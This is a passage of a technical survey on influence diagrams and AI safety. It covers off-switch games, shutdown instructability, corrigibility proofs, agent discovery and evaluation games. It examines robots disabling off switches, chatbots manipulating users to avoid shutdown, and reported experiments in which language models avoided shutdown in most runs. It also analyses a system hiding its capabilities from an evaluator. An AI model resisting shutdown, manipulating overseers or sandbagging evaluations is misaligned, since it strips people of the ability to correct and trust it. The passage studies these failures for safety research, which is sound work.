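where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she tends to allow better actions more often.

The gain from deferring splits in the same way in the two-valued example. At $e=0.1$ the human stops 42 per cent of actions, which would lose 0.42 if she chose them at random. The covariance between her decision and the action's value adds 1.92. The net gain is 1.5, which equals the 2.5 from deferring minus the 1 from acting.

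Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain of the human's preferences, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. In simulations where the robot received a noisy signal of those preferences, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the signal's real quality. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

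### Where the argument can fail

The robot relies on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, it expects $10p-5$ from acting and $5(p-e)$ from deferring. It therefore defers only if

$$e<p<1-e$$

At $e=0.1$ it defers if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose its designers gave it a prior of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. It expects 4.5 from acting and 4.25 from deferring, so it acts, and both get 1 on average instead of the 2.5 they would get if it deferred. An off switch is largely meant for correcting important errors, and Carey and Everitt (2023), who review this objection in *Human Control*, note that a wrong prior can stop human instructions from correcting them.

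A robot that has finished learning raises a similar problem. If it knows the action's value for certain, it acts when the action is good and switches itself off when it is bad, for an average value of 3. Deferring to a human who errs a tenth of the time gives only 2.5. If the robot has learned correctly, bypassing her is better for both. But a robot that is equally certain of something false also bypasses her, and she can no longer correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the off switch is the only source of information in their model. With other sources available, a robot might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

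The robot can also misjudge the human. If it thinks she errs a tenth of the time and she really errs half the time, it defers and gets 0.5, when acting would have given 1. If it overestimates how often she errs, it acts without consulting her when it should have deferred.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch when it has information that the human lacks, even if the human is perfectly rational. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot is about to repair a machine. The robot knows whether its spare part is new or used, and the human knows whether the machine is sound or worn. All four combinations are equally likely, and the robot cannot tell the human about the part.

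| Value of the repair | Sound machine | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| New part | 5 | 1 |
| Used part | 5 | −5 |

If the robot always asked, a human with a worn machine would expect a payoff of (1 − 5)/2 = −2 from the repair and stop it. The robot would then get 2.5 by asking, compared with 3 by going ahead with a new part and 0 by going ahead with a used one. It therefore goes ahead when the part is new and asks when it is used. No other arrangement would give the human a higher payoff, so bypassing her is a problem only if we doubt that the robot shares her payoff or that its information is correct. The paper also proves that a robot can always defer to a human who is rational and fully informed.

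### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple example of an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a payoff that depends on preferences only the human knows. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) formalises this idea. The robot has to infer the preferences from the human's actions, and the human can choose actions that make this easier.

Hammond and colleagues draw such a game as a MAID with three time steps. A chance variable $P^H$ represents the human's preferences. At each step $t$, the human and the robot choose actions $A_t^H$ and $A_t^R$ in a shared state $S_t$. Their actions lead to the next state and to a reward $R_{t+1}$. The reward counts as a payoff for both, but only the human observes it.

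Suppose the only decision left is the robot's second action. The graph has the path $P^H\to A_2^H\to A_2^R$, and the robot can learn something useful about the human's preferences from her action. The graph therefore allows a response incentive on the preferences, as the designers of an assistant would want. It also has the path $A_2^R\to S_3\to R_3$, which allows an instrumental control incentive on the next state, and a robot without that incentive would be no help.

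The same diagram allows a less welcome incentive for the robot's first action. A path runs from that action through the second state to the human's second action, and then to a later reward. The robot may therefore gain by influencing what the human does, including the actions from which it infers her preferences. The graph doesn't show whether this influence is helpful preparation or manipulation.

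### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt put different approaches to shutdown into one framework. Their model is a single-agent influence diagram with the path

$$D_1\to H\to D_2\to S\to U$$

The system first makes a decision ($D_1$), which may influence whether the human requests shutdown ($H$). It then decides whether to comply ($D_2$). $H = 0$ means that the human requests shutdown, and $S = 0$ means that the system and any subagents it has created have actually shut down. $U$ is the human's utility. The human's choice is modelled as a chance variable, so she can behave in any way, rational or not.

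In their example, a chatbot earns its reward by keeping a person talking. It could steer the conversation so that she doesn't ask to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she has asked. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it rules out both, along with a third way of escaping control:

1. Obedience: if someone imposes a shutdown request, the system shuts down with certainty, $P^\pi(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$.
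2. Vigilance: under this policy, the human always requests shutdown when the information she has implies that continuing would be worse for her.
3. Caution: shutting down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility, $\mathbb E^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge0$.

Without the third condition, a system could make itself indispensable. Suppose it makes continuing worth −5 to the human and shutting down worth −10. A vigilant human then has no reason to request shutdown, and she gets −5 even though the system would have obeyed her.

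Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human requests shutdown and the system obeys. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

The guarantee is modest, because in the off-switch game a deferring robot paired with a human who stops everything meets all three conditions, yet both get 0. The requirements are also strict. At $e=0.1$ the human lets through a tenth of the bad actions, so she is not vigilant and the theorem doesn't apply, even though both have an expected payoff of 2.5. A human who mistakenly stops good actions can still be vigilant.

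Some manipulation also remains possible. A system could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant user need not stop it if the user is better off overall. Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability by behaviour rather than intention, which makes it easier to test, but they stress that it depends on both the system and the particular human. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

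### Obeying a person or anticipating her

A system might instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it always shuts down when continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not she asks. If such a policy is cautious, it also guarantees her at least zero, and she doesn't have to supervise it.

But she may have less control. In one version of the chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the user into requesting the reverse of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she says, so she always gets the right result. If she changed her mind and wanted the chatbot just to obey her, she would get −1, whereas shutdown would have given her 0.

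To capture this difference, Carey and Everitt formalise *non-obstruction*, an idea from Alexander Turner. Roughly, a policy is non-obstructive for a given change in the human's values and behaviour if, after that change, she would still do at least as well as she would with shutdown. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every such change that doesn't make the human less vigilant.

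The proof shows why the definition requires certainty. If a system would disobey in even one rare situation, we can imagine a human for whom disobeying in that situation is so harmful that shutdown would have been better. A designer who considers such extreme values implausible could accept a weaker standard, but would lose the general guarantee.

The two routes lead to the same behaviour when the system remains uncertain. Suppose a shutdown aligned system is cautious, doesn't always shut down and can reliably shut itself down. Suppose also that it can never rule out that shutdown is better when the human requests it or fails to be vigilant. Then it has to keep her vigilant and obey the requests she actually makes. This agrees with the off-switch result and has the same limit, because a system that becomes certain no longer meets the uncertainty condition.

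### How four algorithms fare

Carey and Everitt compare three existing methods with one of their own.

| Method | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | its reward, plus compensation that removes any reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request | it doesn't prepare for shutdown, so it may create subagents that nobody can stop |
| Causal indifference | its reward if someone imposes "continue", plus a shutdown reward if someone imposes "stop" | it prepares to obey, but has no reason to keep the human properly informed |
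| CIRL | the human's utility, which it infers | it may overrule her if its beliefs about her are wrong |
| Constrained optimisation | any reward, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | designers need a way to specify vigilance and caution |

Causal indifference is a path-specific objective that leaves out the system's influence on the shutdown request. It can yield a fully shutdown instructable policy, whereas utility indifference guarantees obedience only to requests that would actually occur. Both results assume that the human will stay vigilant if the system has no reason to influence the request.

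That assumption fails in one counterexample, where manipulating the human also earns the system some reward directly. Both kinds of indifferent system manipulate her for that reward, and she sometimes fails to request shutdown when she should. Her expected utility is −1/4, even though both systems obey every request she makes. As in the earlier recommender example, removing a system's incentive to influence someone doesn't prevent it from influencing them as a side effect.

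The counterexample for CIRL uses three equally likely preferences. Manipulation distorts the human's report of her preference, but the robot expects a particular distortion and can reverse it. Manipulation also brings a small gain, so the robot manipulates her and expects a payoff slightly above 2/3. If the distortion differs from what the robot expected, it reverses the distortion incorrectly and she gets −2/3. A robot that did not manipulate her and followed her report would get 2/3 in both cases.

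Constrained optimisation avoids these failures by definition because it accepts only policies that meet the three conditions. But two of those conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that utility could have the system maximise it directly, and would need instructions much less. They see the definition as a target for methods that need less knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

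Obedience doesn't refer to the human's utility, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other systems.

### Later work on shutdown

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds directly on the benefit theorem. Nayebi gives an assistant five separate goals: to defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. The goals' weights differ so much that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. In a one-step off-switch game with partial observation, he proves that the best policy always waits for the human, whatever the assistant believes about the action.

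This removes the overconfidence problem, but the assistant now also defers to people who judge badly. In our example, it would defer even at $e=0.7$, and both would have an expected payoff of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility, meaning openness to correction and shutdown, nor benefit to the human implies the other. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. He criticises their framework for assuming access to an explicit human utility. His method doesn't need that access to make the assistant defer, but his benefit guarantee still depends on two conditions that refer to that utility.

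He also extends the guarantees to tasks with many steps and to goals the assistant has learned imperfectly, where he bounds the probability of a violation. No general procedure can decide whether an assistant that someone has tampered with will ever violate the guarantees.

Deference can also come from training. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contains the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI system learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone, rather than deferring because it is uncertain about the human's preferences. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker condition than shutdown instructability, requiring only that an agent eventually shut down. It acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a time or influence the decision improperly.

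Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much of this protection we need. He argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown depends on assumptions nobody has adequately supported, and that the proposed solutions make systems less useful. In the most comprehensive experiment he discusses, researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

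Thorstad points out that the task involved no serious harm, and that in a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires shutdown after every request, so a system that complies only with carefully worded requests would still fail. The experiment also did not test vigilance or caution. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests obedience more widely by inserting shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks, which comes closer to the definition's condition that someone imposes the request from outside.

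## Finding the agents and modelling agents who disagree about the game

To draw an influence diagram, we have to choose which variables are decisions, who makes them and what each agent is trying to maximise. These choices are obvious in the job-market game but not in a machine-learning system with several trained parts. A mistake here can make every later result about incentives wrong. Even with a correct diagram, we can mispredict behaviour if the agents believe they are playing a different game.

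### What makes something an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

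Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a policy learned from rewards usually stays fixed once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy.

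In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$ and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

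$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

If the mouse tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so it goes right. If we changed $q$ to 0.1, or made the ice so slippery that $p$ was 0.25, the two probabilities would swap. The mouse would go left if it knew about the change, so it is an agent.

### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm for discovering a game graph. We start with some ordinary variables, each with a mechanism variable $\mathrm M_V$, without knowing which ordinary variables are decisions. Unlike in a mechanised MAID, an arrow may point into any mechanism variable.

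1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables $W$ and $V$, including the mechanism variables, fix all the others and vary $W$. If the distribution of $V$ changes, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$.
2. Find out what the system values for its own sake. An arrow from $\mathrm M_W$ to $\mathrm M_V$ is *terminal* if it passes two checks: $\mathrm M_V$ can still respond to $\mathrm M_W$ when $W$ no longer affects any other ordinary variable, and it stops responding when $V$ no longer affects any.
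3. Label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from $\mathrm M_W$ to $\mathrm M_V$, then $W$ is a utility variable and $V$ is a decision. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, step 1 produces the chain $D\to X\to U$ and arrows into $\mathrm M_D$ from $\mathrm M_X$ and $\mathrm M_U$. To check the arrow from $\mathrm M_X$, we make the mouse's chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so this arrow isn't terminal.

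The arrow from $\mathrm M_U$ passes the first check because $U$ doesn't affect anything else. For the second check, we put the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice. It then has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, so the arrow is terminal. The algorithm therefore labels $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility variable and $X$ a chance variable. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

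The mouse must be able to learn about any change to a mechanism. If it plays repeatedly, we can change the ice in every round, wait until its behaviour settles, and then measure its decision rule over many more rounds. To intervene on an ordinary variable, we change it in a single round after the mouse's behaviour has settled, so the mouse can't adapt.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

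- If we link every decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it can affect, each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's group.
- After every change to the mechanisms, every agent plays a best response in every decision context.
- An agent with several equally good rules always chooses among them in the same order of preference.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
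- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

Under weaker conditions the algorithm still finds the decisions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

The first assumption excludes assistance games, where the human and the robot share a payoff. The algorithm would treat them as a single agent, because terminal arrows connect all their decisions to the same utility variable. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Ben's payoff, while Ben's choice affects both payoffs and he can't see what she chose. No change to Ann's payoffs would give her a reason to choose differently, so the algorithm labels her decision a chance variable. Yet Ann might gain by publicly committing to a rule, as the leader did in the earlier game, because Ben would respond to it, and the assumptions exclude that kind of reasoning.

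### Errors that a plain diagram hides

The redesigned recommender in Everitt and colleagues' paper is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts. Whether this removes the incentive to change users' opinions depends on how the designers train that model. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram looks the same either way; the difference appears only in the mechanised graph.

In our earlier example, moderate users clicked calm posts with probability 0.4 and polarising posts with probability 0.3. Partisan users clicked polarising posts with probability 0.6. Suppose the model learns from past users who became partisan after seeing polarising posts. It predicts 0.6 for those posts, so the recommender shows them. If the posts had left past users moderate, the model would have predicted 0.3, and the recommender would have shown calm posts.

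The recommender therefore adapts to how posts change people's opinions. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. This condition is built into mechanised MAIDs, so an analyst who uses one has to check that it is true.

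A second error comes from overlooking an agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic tries to predict accurately the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Together they steer the environment towards high rewards. But a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent makes the system appear to have no incentive to influence its environment or its reward, because neither lies on a path from the critic's decision to its payoff.

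The algorithm identifies both parts as agents with different payoffs, so the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also correct, and in that diagram the system has an incentive to control both the environment and the reward.

Kenton and colleagues also correct Langlois and Everitt's diagram of an agent whose actions a human can override. The diagram had an arrow from the override to the agent's policy, which made it look as though the agent saw the override before acting. The agent actually adapts to the general way the human overrides it, which the mechanised graph represents with an arrow between mechanisms.

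### Retraining and the choice of variables

These experiments may take a lot of work. If a trained policy no longer changes, we can't use it to observe how it would have adapted, so we may have to retrain the system in every altered environment. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test, each with many possible settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues note that there are more efficient ways to find the arrows, and that experiments are easy to run in software simulations. We can also use the algorithm as a thought experiment, as they did to correct the diagrams above.

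Testing people is easier, because we can tell them what has changed. This might also work for language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an ambulance was on its way and found that its advice changed. But we then have to decide whether the model has adopted a new decision rule or applied its old rule to a new observation.

The algorithm's answer depends on which variables we model as mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that nothing in the method determines what counts as a mechanism. They describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. The algorithm finds an agent if we model the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if we model it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both models.

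Leaving out a variable can also change the labels. If we leave the cheese out of the icy example, the mouse still seems to adapt to the ice for its own sake, so the algorithm labels its position a utility variable. If we leave out the mouse's choice instead, its position seems to adapt to where the cheese is, so the algorithm labels the position a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables we choose. They advise choosing only variables that we know how to measure and change, and whose values don't logically rule one another out.

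### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of goal-directedness that gives a degree instead of a yes or no and doesn't need mechanism variables. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function $\mathcal U$ to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues $\mathcal U$ with some level of skill.

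To make such predictions, we find the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its skill. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

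Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\hat\pi$ ranges over the predicting policies, and $n_D$ is the number of actions available at decision $D$.

Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages log ½ = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because the measure treats systematically avoiding something as equally goal-directed.

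MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG. They also prove that MEG is zero when the system acts at random or can't affect the goal, and that it reaches its maximum when the system always takes the only optimal action.

If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. A means can then look like an end, because if a set of variables d-separates a decision from an outcome, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. In the icy example, the mouse would seem to pursue its position at least as strongly as the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows distinguish the two only because the experimenter breaks the link between them.

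MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid, in which an agent heads for a goal along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. When the agent took random actions 10 per cent of the time, its MEG for the true reward was 2.4. At 50 per cent it was 0.20, and at 90 per cent it was close to zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the MEG of an optimal policy for each goal size.

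| Length of the goal, in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG when the method searches for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They report that MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task and so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score rose again for the largest goal. The scores in the last column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better. That search gives only a lower bound, and in the first row it scored below the true reward, so it probably missed the best-fitting goal.

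This method doesn't require retraining, because it measures the policy the system already has, but we do need to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The drawback is that MEG can't distinguish a goal from an accident. Suppose the rock in the pipe could have been any of ten sizes, and only its actual size blocks the water. The rock's "policy" is then the only optimal one for blocking the pipe, so it gets the maximum score of log 10, or 2.3. Widening the pipe would show that the rock doesn't adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under such interventions might fix the problem, but leave this for later work.

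The choice of variables matters here too. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow any utility function over them, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. If we leave out the variable a system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

### Networks of influence diagrams

Even if we identify the agents correctly, they may disagree with us, or with one another, about the game. Gal and Pfeffer's *Networks of Influence Diagrams* represents such disagreements with a graph whose nodes, called blocks, are MAIDs. Each block is a model that agents may use to make their decisions. Within a block, a chance variable called a Mod node represents one agent's beliefs about which block is used to make a particular decision. Blocks can refer to one another in a cycle, as when Alice reasons about Bob's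 reasoning about her.

In their example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to order a pitch-out, a throw that makes a runner easier to catch but has a drawback. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to pitch out. Each manager thinks the other will follow the experts with probability 0.7 and otherwise choose a best response.

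The strategies in the paper don't follow from its payoffs, which make stealing worse for Alice whatever Bob does. We therefore use invented payoffs for Alice and their negatives for Bob.

| | Bob pitches out | Bob pitches normally |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals | −2 | 2 |
| Alice stays put | 1 | 0 |

Without the experts, the only equilibrium is for Alice to steal with probability 0.2 and Bob to pitch out with probability 0.4. To include the experts, we need three blocks: the game itself, a block in which Alice always steals, and a block in which Bob always pitches out. Alice now expects a pitch-out with probability at least 0.7, so she doesn't steal. Bob expects her to steal with probability at least 0.7, so he pitches out. Alice is right about what Bob will do, but Bob wastes a pitch because he is wrong about her.

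An agent can also have a Mod node for its own decision, which lets us separate what it should do from what it does. If Alice gave in to the experts half the time, she would steal with probability ½, even though her best response would still be to stay put. Her expected payoff would be ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −0.5, instead of the 1 she could get by staying put. The Mod node can also depend on an earlier decision, so the model can represent people who become too optimistic about a plan once they have chosen it.

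We solve a network by converting it into a single large MAID and finding a Nash equilibrium. The conversion makes separate copies of the events that follow a decision, because each agent may expect different ones. Gal and Pfeffer show that their networks can represent the same situations as Bayesian games, economists' standard model of uncertainty about other players, but that a Bayesian game may be exponentially larger. A network they used to play rock-paper-scissors beat the top programs from a competition without being given their strategies in advance.

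### Beliefs about beliefs without a common prior

Foxabbott and colleagues classify these networks among the models that assume a common prior. Under this assumption, the agents start with the same probabilities and differ only because they have received different information. Their own framework, the incomplete-information MAID, drops it. The basic unit is a *subjective MAID*, which consists of a game and each agent's beliefs about which subjective MAID is the real one:

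$$S=\big(\mathcal M^S,\,(P_i^S)_{i\in N}\big)$$

Agents hold beliefs about subjective MAIDs, which themselves contain beliefs, so a short list of subjective MAIDs can describe an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. One item on the list represents the actual situation. The only restriction is that each agent must know its own beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the actual situation.

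Their example is the earlier evaluation game, in which a person tests the honesty of an AI system whose true capabilities she can see. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1, and she gets 1 for deploying an honest system. The system gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she does not. But the system believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities, that she sees only its report, and that she gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for deploying a capable one. Two subjective MAIDs are enough to describe this disagreement.

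| Subjective MAID | Game | What the evaluator is certain of | What the system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ (actual) | honesty test | $S_1$ | $S_2$ |
| $S_2$ | capability test | $S_2$ | $S_2$ |

The system is wrong about the game and about the evaluator's beliefs, while the evaluator is right about both. No common prior $p$ can produce these beliefs. It would have to satisfy

$$p(S')=\sum_{S}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } S'$$

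The system gives $S_1$ probability zero in both rows, so $p(S_1)$ would have to be zero, but the evaluator is certain of $S_1$.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their framework is equivalent to game trees with incomplete information, at the stage where each agent already knows its own beliefs. Translating between the two preserves each agent's expected payoff under its own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium therefore exists if the list of subjective MAIDs is finite, every variable has finitely many values and the agents have perfect recall.

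They argue, however, that Nash equilibrium is the wrong solution here. Suppose the system always reports low capabilities. The evaluator deploys it only if the report is true, but her policy also has to specify what she would do in the capability test. She is certain that she isn't in that test, so planning to act at random there doesn't lower her expected payoff. Against a random evaluator, every report gives the system the same expected payoff, so these policies form an equilibrium. But the system thinks that everybody knows this is a capability test. It has no reason to expect her to act at random, because always deploying it in that test would give her an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

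Their alternative limits how deep the beliefs go. At the lowest level, an agent treats everybody else's policy as fixed and just maximises its own expected payoff. We then put the resulting policy into the level above, solve for the agent there, and continue upwards until we reach the actual game. Each agent must give some probability to every observation it might face, so that it always has a basis for choosing. Foxabbott and colleagues call the result a recursive best response. In the example it has three steps:

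1. The system thinks that the evaluator expects honest reports. In a capability test, her best response would be to deploy it only if it reports low capabilities.
2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The evaluator anticipates this, but she can see its true capabilities, so she deploys it only when the report is true.

She therefore deploys the system 90 per cent of the time. It gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, although it expected 1 and could have got 1 by being honest. The evaluator gets 0.9 instead of 1.

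The result depends on what we assume at the lowest level. Suppose the system thought that the evaluator expected reports to be the reverse of the truth. In a capability test, it would then expect her to deploy it only after a report of high capabilities, so it would always report high capabilities. Foxabbott and colleagues claim that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, the requirement that every agent expects every other to respond sensibly. But at the lowest level the evaluator doesn't treat the system as a rational agent, so the analyst still has to justify the assumption made there.

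### A system that is unsure what is being tested

The system in this example is certain about the test, and wrong. The definition also allows it to be unsure. Suppose it thinks that it faces a capability test with probability $w$ and an honesty test otherwise, and that the evaluator will respond as described above. If its capabilities are high, its expected payoffs are

$$\text{report low: } w-(1-w)=2w-1,\qquad \text{report high: } -w+(1-w)=1-2w$$

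It therefore hides its capabilities if $w$ is above ½ and reports them honestly if $w$ is below ½. The same system can pass or fail depending on what it thinks the test is for, so an evaluator can't interpret the result without some idea of what the system believes. The reasoning also applies to a system that is unsure whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, if it expects people to respond differently in the two cases. Foxabbott and colleagues described a hypothetical system and ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how real systems form such beliefs.

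If everybody agreed on the value of $w$, an ordinary MAID would be enough. It would have a chance variable for the type of test, with no arrow from that variable to the system's decision. The larger framework becomes useful when the evaluator is wrong about what the system believes.

Suppose she really is running a capability test, sees only the report, and deploys the system only if it reports low capabilities. One system in five is highly capable. She thinks $w$ is below ½, so she trusts the reports and expects an average payoff of 0.8. If $w$ is actually above ½, every system reports low capabilities and she deploys them all, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, which is worse than deploying none of them.
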